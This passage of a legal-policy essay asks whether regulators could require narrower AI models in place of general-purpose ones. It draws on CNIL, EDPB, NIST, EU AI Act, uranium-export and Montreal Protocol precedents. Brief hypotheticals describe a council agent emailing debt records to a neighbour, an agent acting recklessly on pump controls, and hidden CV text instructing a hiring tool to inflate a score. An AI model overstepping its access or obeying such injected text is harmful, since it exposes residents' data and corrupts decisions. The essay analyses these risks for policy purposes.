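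The sheet gives the example of analysing the meaning of a text. A developer could do this with a neural network trained on labelled texts, a set of decision trees, or an algorithm that groups similar texts without labels. To choose among them, the developer can read the research literature, look at what others in the field use, or build small prototypes and compare the results.

The CNIL has worded the condition of equal effectiveness in more than one way. In the 2024 sheet, the simpler method has to serve the objectives or achieve the same result. In *AI system development* (2026), the current summary of its recommendations, the CNIL tells developers to focus on the technique that achieves the desired result, "or of the same order", with as little personal data as possible. That is looser than the CJEU's "just as effectively" standard. In the invented figures for the council's letter sorter,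 the classifier got 93 per cent of letters right and the restricted general-purpose model 95 per cent. Those results are arguably of the same order, so the classifier could replace the model under the 2026 wording but would fail the CJEU's test.

CNIL's *Public consultation* (2024), a reply to 43 contributions on the draft sheets, explains that "must" in the guidance marks an existing legal obligation, while recommendations use softer wording. Developers may depart from a recommendation if they can justify doing so. The preference for simpler methods is therefore CNIL's interpretation of data minimisation. A developer who ignores it breaks the law only if that interpretation is correct, which a court would have to decide.

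Some contributors objected that they could not know which architecture would work best until they had tried it on data. The CNIL replied that minimisation sets no fixed threshold and does not forbid large datasets, but that developers should work out what data they need before collecting them. It also said that deep learning must be reserved for cases where a more economical alternative does not exist. The CNIL's *Développement des systèmes d'IA*, a checklist published in July 2025, places the choice of algorithm under the necessity test for legitimate interests. Developers relying on that ground should check that the algorithm uses as little personal data as the objective allows, and document why they need machine learning, particularly deep learning.

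All of this guidance covers the development of AI systems, including fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data), but not their deployment. CNIL's *Regulations on the protection of personal data* also excludes law enforcement, state security and defence, although it suggests that developers in those fields might take inspiration from the sheets.

The restriction to development would have an odd result for the council. The sheets would require the council to explain why keyword rules were not good enough if it trained its own classifier on residents' old letters, which counts as developing an AI system, but not if it rented a finished language model and gave it a list of twelve departments.

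Even if the sheets covered the rented model, they might favour it over the classifier. The classifier needs thousands of old letters for training, whereas the language model may need none, because its provider has already trained it on an enormous amount of other people's data. Someone who counted only the personal data that the council added could conclude that minimisation favours the more capable system, but would probably conclude the opposite after including the provider's training data. The CNIL suggests comparing a pre-trained model with one that the developer trains, but it does not explain how to allocate the data already used to train the pre-trained model.

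### French advice on generative and general-purpose systems

CNIL's separate guidance for organisations that deploy generative AI, *How to Deploy Generative AI* (2024), recommends starting from a concrete need, listing authorised and prohibited uses, and favouring local, secure and specialised systems. Here, "specialised" means fine-tuned, so a large language model further trained on council letters would qualify even if it could still do unrelated tasks.

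CNIL's *Q&A on the Use of Generative AI Systems* adds that the requirements should be stricter when a system helps make decisions about customers, job candidates or citizens than when it helps employees with their writing. CNIL generally prefers that organisations use on-premises systems to process personal data, since the supplier has almost exclusive control of a system that organisations reach over the internet. But it accepts that on-premises systems are expensive and that small local authorities may share infrastructure. None of this advice requires a deployer to show that a narrower model would have failed.

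Developers of general-purpose systems have to define a purpose too. The CNIL considers "the development and improvement of an AI system" too broad. The developer should name the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions that are technically feasible. As good practice, it can also name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and the "functionalities excluded by design".

That last item is only a suggestion about how to describe the purpose in more detail, though it sounds like capability minimization. The regulator uses "good practice" for measures that go beyond what the law requires. For example, a developer could list face recognition as an excluded function of an image model without having to identify every other ability that its customers do not need.

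In its 2024 design sheet, the CNIL recognises something like surplus capability. It notes that some AI techniques can perform complex tasks beyond the provider's initial objectives, and recommends defining the expected functions precisely to avoid collecting too much data. That reason would not apply if the extra abilities involved no extra data.

CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024) says that anyone who uses personal data to develop a general-purpose system must formally assess the risks, because it is usually impossible to list all of the system's uses. The developer must then plan measures against those risks, but does not have to show that a less general system would be inadequate.

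### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

In September 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board's reply, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), is addressed to national regulators and does not impose duties directly on companies. But if a regulator does not follow such an opinion, the GDPR allows the Board to settle the matter with a binding decision.

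The EDPB's section on necessity applies to organisations that rely on legitimate interests to develop or deploy a model. The EDPB wants regulators to compare the volume of personal data involved with alternatives that "may reasonably be available" and would work "just as effectively". For AI models, this wording partly addresses Novovic's complaint that the EDPB rejects processing whenever a milder alternative is conceivable.

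The Board also states that processing personal data is unnecessary if a model that processes none could achieve the purpose. This is the closest the opinion comes to requiring a different model. Suppose a company wants to predict how many people will call its helpline each hour. If daily totals give equally good predictions, the company should not train a model on individual customers' records. But the model trained on totals could be larger and more sophisticated than the one trained on customer records.

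In *Huber*, the case about Germany's register of foreign nationals, Advocate General Poiares Maduro advised the CJEU that an alternative did not have to be the most effective system as long as it could "perform adequately". The CJEU did not go that far, and its standard requires an alternative to be equally effective. Under the Advocate General's standard, the council would have to use the classifier if 93 per cent was adequate, however well the general-purpose model did. The EDPB's opinion quotes the Advocate General in a footnote, but its own text uses the CJEU's standard.

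Technical safeguards can also help an organisation meet the necessity test, for example by making it harder to identify people from the data. The organisation can therefore improve its legal position without reducing what its model can do.

The GDPR does not apply to the use of an AI model if the model is anonymous and its use involves no personal data. The EDPB treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant.

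If the model is not anonymous, a deployer should assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. How detailed the assessment should be depends on the risks. A council that rents a language model therefore has some duty to ask where the model came from, but it could do this thoroughly without considering whether it needed a language model.

### A British questionnaire and a UNESCO principle

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office oversees how British intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies use surveillance powers. In April 2025, its Technology Advisory Panel published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, a set of questions about AI models. One of the first is why AI is more appropriate than any other automated way of achieving a similar purpose. The panel suggests explaining why the past is a good guide to future behaviour and why a rules-based approach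 would not be suitable.

These questions apply at the concept stage, before anyone has built the model. Other questions cover development, operation and the use of the results. For instance, the panel asks whether greater intrusion during training could reduce intrusion later. An agency might train a model on more people's messages so that it wrongly flags fewer people once in use. A necessity test based only on the amount of training data would leave out that benefit.

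Nobody has to answer the questions. The TAP states that the aid is not IPCO policy or the legal test of proportionality under the Investigatory Powers Act, and that there are no correct or incorrect answers. The aid ends with nine example questions for an overall evaluation, on topics such as data volumes, bias, testing and staff training. None of them repeats the earlier question of whether rules would have been enough.

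The aid is still a useful model for a binding rule, because it makes an organisation compare techniques before spending money on one. As drafted, though, it compares AI only with other kinds of automation. The council could explain convincingly why keyword rules fail with letters about several subjects, but that explanation would support both the classifier and the general-purpose model. A rule about generality would also need a question about why a narrower AI model would not be enough.

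UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under the Recommendation, organisations should justify both the choice to use an AI system and the choice of AI method. The method should be "appropriate and proportional" to a legitimate aim, suit the context and have a sound scientific basis. Under the Recommendation's environmental provisions, states should ensure that organisations favour methods that use data, energy and other resources efficiently.

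This principle is broader than anything in the French or EU guidance because it is not limited to personal data. But the Recommendation is not binding, even on the states that adopted it. It also sets no measure of proportionality, so it leaves open whether a general-purpose model is disproportionate for sorting letters if it is cheap, accurate and confined to twelve labels. A government could adopt the principle in its purchasing rules, but it would have to decide what to compare and how much better the more capable system must be.

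### Energy use and unnecessary functions

Environmental policy is another reason to ask whether a large model is necessary. In 2024 AFNOR, the French standards body, published Spec 2314, a specification for "frugal" AI, after work with the environment ministry, companies and researchers. To call an AI service frugal, an organisation has to show that it needs AI and that no solution using fewer resources would meet the same objective. The organisation should also have questioned the need itself, and the companies that make, supply and buy the service should all work to reduce its environmental impact.

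The specification is voluntary, although a public buyer could write it into a contract. It measures environmental impact, which gives the council a reason to prefer the classifier even if both systems handle the same letters on the same computers. A large language model generally needs much more computation to choose one of twelve labels. However, energy use is only a rough guide to capability. Halving the energy a model needs for each letter would improve its environmental case without making it less general.

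American security rules come closer to counting functions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Control CM-7, "least functionality", requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only "mission essential capabilities" and to prohibit or restrict unneeded functions, ports, protocols, software and services. Federal agencies must apply the control to most of their information systems, and contractors may have to under their contracts. CM-7 complements least privilege, the rule that programs and users get only the permissions they need.

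The control exists because every running service gives an attacker another way in. Administrators of a web server should switch off file sharing and remote printing even if nobody has ever misused them. NIST's guidance goes further and advises organisations to limit each component to a single function where feasible, which for ordinary software is very close to capability minimization.

The control is harder to apply to a language model. The administrators of the council's agent could remove its email tool, block its internet access and delete unused software, since these are functions they can list and switch off. But no configuration setting removes the model's ability to write a convincing fraudulent letter, because that ability is not a separate service.

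An auditor could argue that the single-function advice rules out using a component that can write, translate and program just to sort letters. The agency could answer that the component, as configured, has only one function, returning a label. The control covers how organisations "configure" a system, so the agency's reading seems more natural. The agency also decides which capabilities are essential to its mission, and could describe that mission broadly enough to include most of what the model can do.

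### Necessity in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which binds both providers and deployers, requires some uses of AI to be necessary. It prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except where it is "strictly necessary" for a listed objective, such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use and limit its duration, its area and the people it covers. Searches of recorded footage for a suspect must also stay within what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence.

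The same phrase limits the use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Originally, only providers of high-risk systems could use such data for this purpose. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July. Recital 9 of the amending regulation extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits and may exclude some groups. An organisation that wants to test such software using data on applicants' ethnic origin has to show that the data are strictly necessary, but not that it needs that particular software.

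A deployer that puts another company's general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A council that used an office assistant to decide who receives housing benefit would need to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange human oversight, and make sure the system was accurate and secure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the new deadlines for high-risk systems, so most of these duties do not apply yet.

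Two of the duties could lead a provider to consider a narrower model. Article 9 requires it to eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible. If a benefits tool might invent a payment rule, the provider could reduce that risk by replacing free text with a fixed set of outputs, or perhaps by using a smaller model. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to record its key design choices and the reasons for them. Using a general-purpose model would normally be one of these choices.

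Neither duty is a necessity test. A provider can comply with Article 9 by adding filters and human checks to a general-purpose model, if these reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Under Annex IV, it could truthfully record that it chose the model because it already had a licence, and the Act does not make that reason invalid, even if it is a poor one.

Some public bodies and companies must also assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe the intended use, the people affected, the likely harms and the planned safeguards, but the Act does not require them to compare the system with a simpler one. Separate rules for providers of general-purpose models cover matters such as documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. Nothing in the Act appears to require a provider or a deployer to show that a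 general-purpose model was needed.

Two new prohibitions come nearest to regulating a capability. Since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Recital 12 of the amending regulation, providers may still develop the technical capability to generate images. They may not market a system that is intended to produce the banned material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without reasonable safeguards.

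The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Cleaning the data may keep a capability from developing, while the other two leave it in the model and suppress it. The Act accepts all of them if they work well enough, and providers must respond when users find ways around them. A deployer breaks the prohibition only by using a system to make the banned material, so lawful use of a poorly protected system does not break it. The Act therefore does not require deployers to choose a model without a capability, even when legislators have specifically identified that capability as harmful.

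### Purpose limitation for models

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose regulating what happens to a model after training. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule bars an organisation from collecting data for one purpose and using them for an incompatible one. But the rule may not apply to a trained model that contains no identifiable personal data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect depression from the speech of patients who agreed to medical research. An employer could later obtain the model and use it to screen job applicants.

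*Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes that purpose limitation should apply to models as well as data. The developer would define a model's purpose before training, and later users could not reuse the model for an incompatible one. This would protect job applicants, for example, if a model trained on patients' data were later used to assess them. The patients' data rights would do little for the applicants, whose own data was not used in training.

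The proposal limits how people may use a model, not what the model can do. The depression detector already has almost no surplus capability, and the danger comes from using its one ability in the wrong setting. Capability minimization would not prevent an employer from doing that, because the employer needs that same ability and no other.

The proposal is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. If "a general-purpose language model" counts as a purpose, almost every later use is compatible with it and the rule restricts little. Otherwise, nobody could lawfully train such a model without first listing its uses. The French regulator takes a middle position by accepting a purpose that states the type of model and its feasible functions. This makes the purpose more specific on paper, but a developer can list many functions.

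Companies have also pushed for more flexibility in data minimisation. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, argued for a flexible reading in December 2025. The main argument for such a reading is that what is "necessary" depends on the purpose. For example, a model trained on data from too few people may work badly for minorities, so a larger dataset can serve people's rights better than a small one.

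Regulators already accept much of this. The EDPB allows developers to use personal data to avoid bias and errors if they have clearly identified that purpose and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The CNIL does not object to very large training sets as such. Rules can be flexible about the amount of data and still require a strict comparison of techniques. A bank might need records of a million customers to test a credit model fairly, but have no good reason to use deep learning if a simple statistical formula predicts defaults equally well.

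The flexible reading is less convincing if it also covers the choice of purpose. If a developer may define its purpose as building the most capable model possible, it can justify almost any quantity of data, because more data will often improve the model in some respect. The necessity test then has nothing to compare, which is also why the council's agent would pass if its aim were to "improve correspondence".

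### A capable model that uses little personal data

The table sets out whom each text binds and what someone applying it would have to measure.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL design sheet | Nobody directly; it interprets a duty on developers | Personal data |
| EDPB opinion | National regulators, indirectly | Personal data and intrusion |
| TAP aid | Nobody | Suitability of AI, then data, bias and intrusion |
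| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody | Proportionality of the method, with no set measure |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | Those who adopt it or accept it by contract | Environmental impact |
| NIST CM-7 | US federal agencies, some contractors | Functions that can be switched off |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Risks of the intended use; sensitive data |

Suppose a water company wants to run its pumps when electricity is cheap. A conventional optimisation program could schedule them using tank levels and forecasts of demand and prices. Instead, the company uses a general-purpose agent that can also write software and look for weaknesses in a computer network. Pump scheduling requires neither ability, and both could cause serious damage if someone hijacked the agent or it pursued its task recklessly.

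Tank levels and electricity prices are not personal data, so the company has nothing to minimise under the GDPR. CNIL and EDPB guidance would therefore not help, even though the optimisation program might do the job just as well.

The AI Act might not help much either. It treats some AI systems in the water supply as high-risk, but only if they are safety components. Under Recital 7 of the amending regulation, a system intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency does not fulfil a safety function, so the company could argue that its agent only saves electricity. A regulator might disagree if a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water, but even then the company would have to control the risk, not replace the agent.

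Least functionality would be more useful. If the company followed it, engineers would cut the agent off from everything except the pump controls and the data it needs. That would remove much of the danger, but the agent could still send harmful instructions to the pumps. If a later configuration error reconnected it to the wider network, it would also still be able to write software.

The British panel's question about why AI is better than another automated approach fits this case best. To answer it, the company would have to explain what the agent does for pump scheduling that the optimisation program cannot. No British rule requires the company to answer, and the French frugal-AI specification, which would raise a similar question about energy, is voluntary.

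## Whether a law could require narrower models

No rule requires the water company to choose the optimisation program over its agent, but a legislature could pass one. Laws in other fields, including two from 1992, already restrict a hazardous material where a safer one will do.

### The American rule on enriched uranium

Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Companies that make medical isotopes also place small pieces of it, called targets, in reactors. Because thieves or governments could divert this uranium to make a nuclear weapon, the United States encourages users to switch to low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20 per cent uranium-235.

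Section 134 of the Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license an export of highly enriched uranium to a research reactor only if there is "no alternative nuclear reactor fuel or target" of lower enrichment "that can be used in that reactor". The buyer must also promise to switch once a usable alternative exists, and the US government must be actively developing one.

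The definitions in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2160d (Further restrictions on exports)* set a fairly low bar for an alternative fuel. The fuel must have been qualified by a government programme and must permit the "large majority" of the reactor's experiments and isotope production "without a large percentage increase in the total cost of operating the reactor". A low-enriched fuel can therefore rule out the export of highly enriched fuel even if it makes a few experiments impossible, which it could not do if the law strictly required equal effectiveness. But only fuel enriched below 20 per cent counts as an alternative, so the Commission may still license 90 per cent fuel for a reactor that could run on 45 per cent.

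Under a similar rule for AI, the council's classifier would surely do the large majority of the work, since it sorts 93 per cent of letters correctly. It would cost £25,000 more than the restricted general-purpose model in the first year. If the post room costs £400,000 a year to run (also an invented figure), that would raise its costs by about 6 per cent, which a regulator might not call large. A regulator who compared only software costs would find the classifier six times as expensive. The uranium rule uses the cost of operating the whole reactor, which favours substitution.

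### How far reactors switched, and what the exemption cost

By about 2017, only two facilities outside the United States still ran on American highly enriched fuel, one in Belgium and one in France, according to Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money*. The export rule was probably only part of the reason. A US conversion programme had funded research and helped reactor operators since 1978, and by the same time it had converted 68 reactors worldwide, including some that used other countries' uranium.

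NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) gives a higher total, but that total includes reactors that closed. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) found that very few of the closures resulted from efforts to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium. The programme recorded 18 conversions and 6 closures from 2004 to 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 closures from 2009 to 2014. It also counted a reactor as converted once operators inserted a single low-enriched fuel assembly.

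Conversions slowed because many of the reactors that could use existing fuels had already switched. The programme moved its completion date from 2018 to 2035, partly because it had added reactors and partly because a new fuel had failed tests. The last two reactor cores at Kyoto University needed a fuel that nobody had yet made, and the project took a decade. A law requiring narrower AI might also lead to the easiest replacements first, and then reach tasks for which a narrower model still has to be invented.

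Buyers could also turn to other suppliers. The United States refused to supply a new German research reactor designed for highly enriched fuel, so Germany signed a supply agreement with Russia in 1998. According to *Production of new highly enriched uranium in Russia for the FRM-II* (Glaser and Podvig, 2017), Russia has used its role as supplier since 2012 to justify producing new weapon-grade uranium.

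Congress weakened the rule in 2005 by exempting uranium exports to five countries for making medical isotopes. Senator Richard Burr argued that producers needed a secure supply. His opponents said the rule had not interrupted the supply, and they won a Senate vote 52 to 46. A House-Senate conference committee then restored the exemption. A government laboratory had already found low-enriched uranium an acceptable replacement, according to Amlin's *Hill Weakens Uranium Export Rules*, but some companies did not want to pay for the switch.

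Eleven years later, low-enriched targets produced only about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, the most commonly used medical isotope, and three of the five main suppliers used none, according to the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016). Congress had by then passed a law to end the exports once there was enough supply from other sources. The secretaries of Energy and Health and Human Services triggered the ban in December 2021 by certifying that supply was sufficient. By then, all four major foreign producers had adopted low-enriched targets, according to NPPP (2021), a research project whose coordinator drafted the 1992 rule. The US government had also committed over $200 million to sharing the cost of new domestic production, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Secretaries of Energy and Health and Human Services Jointly Certify Sufficient* (2021).

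The exemption therefore allowed sixteen more years of exports, although nobody can know how quickly producers would have switched without it. Its defenders could fairly point out that patients kept getting their scans.

### Essential uses under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1992, its member states agreed that essential uses could continue after the phase-out dates. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and if there are no "technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for the environment and health.

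A government nominates a use, a panel of technical experts reviews it, and the member states decide together. They may permit new production, even for an essential use, only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions and if existing or recycled stocks are insufficient. The experts also reconsider earlier exemptions. Exemptions can last a long time. In 2013, governments were still deciding on requests to use these chemicals in medical inhalers in 2014.

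It is hard to say how much substitution the test caused, because the phase-out dates applied to every use and the test governed only the exceptions. If the test were applied to AI, its first condition would be much stricter than a necessity test. A company that used a language model to write advertisements would probably fail that condition even if no narrower system could write them, because advertisements are not critical for society.

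### Enrichment is easier to measure than capability

Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment as a single percentage. A higher percentage generally makes the uranium more useful for a weapon, so the measurement tracks the danger reasonably well. The Montreal Protocol avoids the measurement problem by listing the chemicals it controls.

AI capability has no such scale. If one model is better at biology and another at programming, neither is more capable overall. The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models by their "generality", but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) says the Act doesn't explain that word. ESM3 is a protein model that cannot sort the council's letters or write a poem, yet the paper argues that it meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. A rule that favoured narrow models might therefore favour ESM3 over a harmless chatbot.

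The Act's measure of dangerous capability also changes as models improve. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model could therefore fall below the threshold because competitors released better ones, even though its own capabilities had not changed. By contrast, whether uranium counts as low-enriched depends on its own enrichment level, not on how highly others enrich theirs.

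Legislators could use training computation as a proxy for generality, as the European Commission does in its guidelines. Computation can be counted, but it measures the resources used to train a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do. A list of prohibited capabilities, like the Montreal Protocol's list of chemicals, would be clearer, but it would still allow unneeded capabilities that aren't on the list.

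An AI law could more easily copy the uranium rule's method of identifying alternatives. A public programme tests and qualifies new reactor fuels, so operators do not each have to prove that a fuel works. A public laboratory could similarly test narrow AI systems for common jobs, such as sorting letters or reading invoices, and publish the results. Deployers would then know which alternatives they were legally expected to consider.

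### A narrower model as a safer design

Courts might also encourage narrower systems through injury claims, without a new statute. In many American states, a person injured by a badly designed product has to show that the seller could have used a "reasonable alternative design", a practical one that would have reduced the risk. For example, someone who loses a finger in a saw might show that a cheap guard would have prevented the injury and left the saw usable. Not every state requires this proof. In Florida, an alternative design is useful evidence, but claimants can win without it.

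The best-known AI case is in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbot app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge held the app was a product so far as the claim arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The judge did not decide whether the app was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that courts are extending design claims from social media to AI.

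Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) challenges the chatbot's human-like design. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised its flattery, memory and encouragement of long conversations. Darrow's *Character AI Lawsuit* lists stricter moderation, age checks and software to detect users in crisis as the safer alternatives. The company could add these without replacing the language model. Removing the human-like manner would narrow the product somewhat, but the underlying model could still be general-purpose.

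A claimant in another case could propose a narrower model as the alternative design. Suppose the council's agent emails a resident's debt records to a neighbour, and the resident loses a job because of it. The resident could argue that a classifier would have sorted the letter but could not have sent the email. The provider would probably answer that it sells an office assistant and that a classifier is a different product, not a safer version of it. It could also say that the council should have turned off the agent's permission to send email, which is a cheaper alternative design and would have prevented the same injury.

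The Florida ruling creates a further difficulty because a court may decide that a complaint about a model's ability to explain how to do something harmful concerns the ideas in its output, not its design. These claims also require an injury, so a claimant cannot sue over surplus capability that has hurt nobody.

### The EU would have to justify its own mandate

A law requiring narrower models would limit what companies may build, sell and use. The necessity test would then apply to the law itself, comparing it with other safeguards, such as compulsory testing, that might reduce the risk just as much while restricting companies less.

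EU measures must satisfy this proportionality test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the evaluations that the AI Act requires of providers of the most advanced models. The paper compares three ways of measuring whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The cheapest shows the model which parts of the code contain planted flaws. The most expensive uses a larger and more varied set of realistic tasks.

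The expensive test can still be necessary because the cheap one provides less information. Each test can be necessary if no other test reaches its level of effectiveness at the same cost, and the regulator has to choose a level at the balancing step. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests. A model that clearly fails the simplified task is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so the regulator can stop testing. They also note that effectiveness has several dimensions, so no single number can establish that two tests are equally effective.

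A legislature could follow the same sequence and require a narrower model only if the general-purpose one performed badly in tests. Requiring narrower models in every case would be harder to defend, since it would also restrict companies whose general-purpose models had passed.

Companies could also invoke Article 16 of the EU Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business. The CJEU has allowed governments wide room to limit this freedom. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the court upheld an EU rule that made holders of exclusive broadcasting rights let other channels show short news extracts, for no more than the cost of providing access. A higher fee would have restricted the rights holders less, but it might have deterred some channels from showing extracts, so it would not have served the rule's aim as well.

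The freedom to conduct a business can still count against a measure. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at its own expense. The CJEU held that EU law did not permit such an order, partly because so complicated and costly a system would seriously infringe the provider's freedom to conduct its business. A rule that made every company replace its AI models would share some of these features, while a rule for a few dangerous uses would be more like the one in *Sky Österreich*.

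EU regulators also have some discretion over complex technical assessments, as Mougan and colleagues explain. A company challenging a mandate would therefore need more than an expert's opinion that testing is preferable.

### Code and model output as speech

In the United States, providers would probably challenge such a law under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court applied a less demanding form of review because the order targeted what the program did on a computer, not what it expressed to a reader.

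That distinction would help a mandate that concerned only function. For example, a rule requiring companies to route insurance claims with a classifier does not depend on any opinion a general-purpose model might express. The numbers that make up a trained model also seem less expressive than source code, since hardly anyone can read them.

A rule against models that can discuss certain subjects would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Because the rule would depend on content, a court might apply strict scrutiny and require the least restrictive means. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech, and the judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to hold that it was at that early stage. Even if a model has no free speech rights, its provider and users have some, including a right to receive information. A company that wanted to keep its letter sorter could have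 only a weak claim based on that right, but a person who asked a chatbot about tax law could have a stronger one.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has made such mandates harder to adopt. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. If a restriction infringes the rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest counts as compelling only if less restrictive means cannot achieve it. Computational resources include algorithms and machine learning, so the Act would very likely apply to a mandate for narrower models.

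ALEC's *Communications and Technology*, from the conservative group that wrote a model bill of this kind, says the effect is to move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. A Montana city that wanted local insurers to use classifiers would have to prove that testing or access limits could not protect residents, instead of the insurers having to prove that those measures could.

The Act does not displace federal law. It covers only private ownership and use, so the city could still restrict its own purchases. The state legislature could presumably also make an exception in a later statute.

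The Act's only duty for deployers of AI applies to anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure. They must develop a reasonable risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. The bill's original title referred to shutdown capabilities, which legislators replaced with this policy. Critical systems do not include those for a "narrow procedural task", or those that answer questions or generate content in natural language if a usage policy prohibits unlawful content. The exclusions therefore cover many chatbots built on general-purpose models as well as narrow tools.

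Other states have considered similar laws. Arizona passed a more limited one in 2025 that protects computing at home from local rules, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026) records that New Hampshire's bill did not become law. The remaining entries below come from LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* and the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

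| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | Right to Compute Act | In force since 2025 |
| Arizona | HB 2342, on computing at home | Signed in 2025 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Did not pass; sent for further study in 2026 |
| New Hampshire | CACR6, a constitutional amendment | Failed |
| Ohio | HB 392 | In a House committee in March 2026 |
| South Carolina | H 4657 | Introduced; not moving in late April 2026 |
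| Virginia | HB 1521 | Introduced; not moving in late April 2026 |

An LSSC lawyer, quoted in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), objects that there is no "absolute right to do anything" and compares AI rules to bans on indoor smoking. The comparison is reasonable, though supporters of Montana's Act could answer that it allows restrictions the government can justify.

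These bills would make it harder for a city to require deployers to show that their task needs a general-purpose model, and none of the bills would impose that requirement itself. LSSC tracks bills that limit local governments, so its list would not include a bill that imposed the requirement on companies.

### What testing, access limits and monitoring can replace

Whether a mandate passes the necessity step depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The table compares a narrower model with the three safeguards a company would most likely propose instead.

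| Harm | Testing | Access limits | Monitoring | Narrower model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes or sends out records | Finds some faults in advance | Prevent it, if staff set them correctly | May stop it partway | Prevents it, if the model cannot issue commands |
| A hiring tool disadvantages a group | Measures the gap | Little effect | Shows the gap in real use | No effect by itself |
| Hidden text in a CV tells the tool to score it highly | Finds known tricks | Little effect, since the score is a permitted output | May miss it | The tool cannot follow instructions, but applicants can still game it |
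| A user asks a chatbot for help with a crime | Finds gaps in its refusals | Can exclude some users | Detects some requests | Prevents it, if the model lacks the ability |

### A rule for public purchasing

The easiest mandate to justify would be a statute that lets a public body buy general-purpose AI only after recording a test in which the available narrow systems fell short. It would barely restrict anyone's rights, since a council usually has no fundamental right to choose its own software against the legislature's wishes, and a provider has no right to a government contract. EU procurement law requires authorities to treat bidders equally and act proportionately, but the statute should be able to meet those requirements if every bidder may offer a narrow system.

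Limiting what the council's letter-sorting agent can access might achieve most of the rule's aim. A narrower model would add protection mainly if someone set those limits wrongly or later removed them. A court applying the full necessity test might therefore find the purchasing rule unnecessary for this agent. If the test does not apply, the legislature can still adopt the rule as a precaution, just as it could require councils to buy electric vans.

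The practical objection is more serious. A small council may lack the staff to run a fair comparison or enough labelled letters to train a classifier. One remedy would follow the uranium rule, under which Congress allowed exports only while the government was developing alternatives. A ministry could build or test a letter classifier once and offer it to every council. It could also have councils promise, as uranium buyers did, to switch once a suitable alternative exists.

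### A rule for high-risk private uses

Requiring private companies to use narrower models in areas such as hiring, insurance and essential services would restrict their freedom to do business, so the state would need evidence for each aim.

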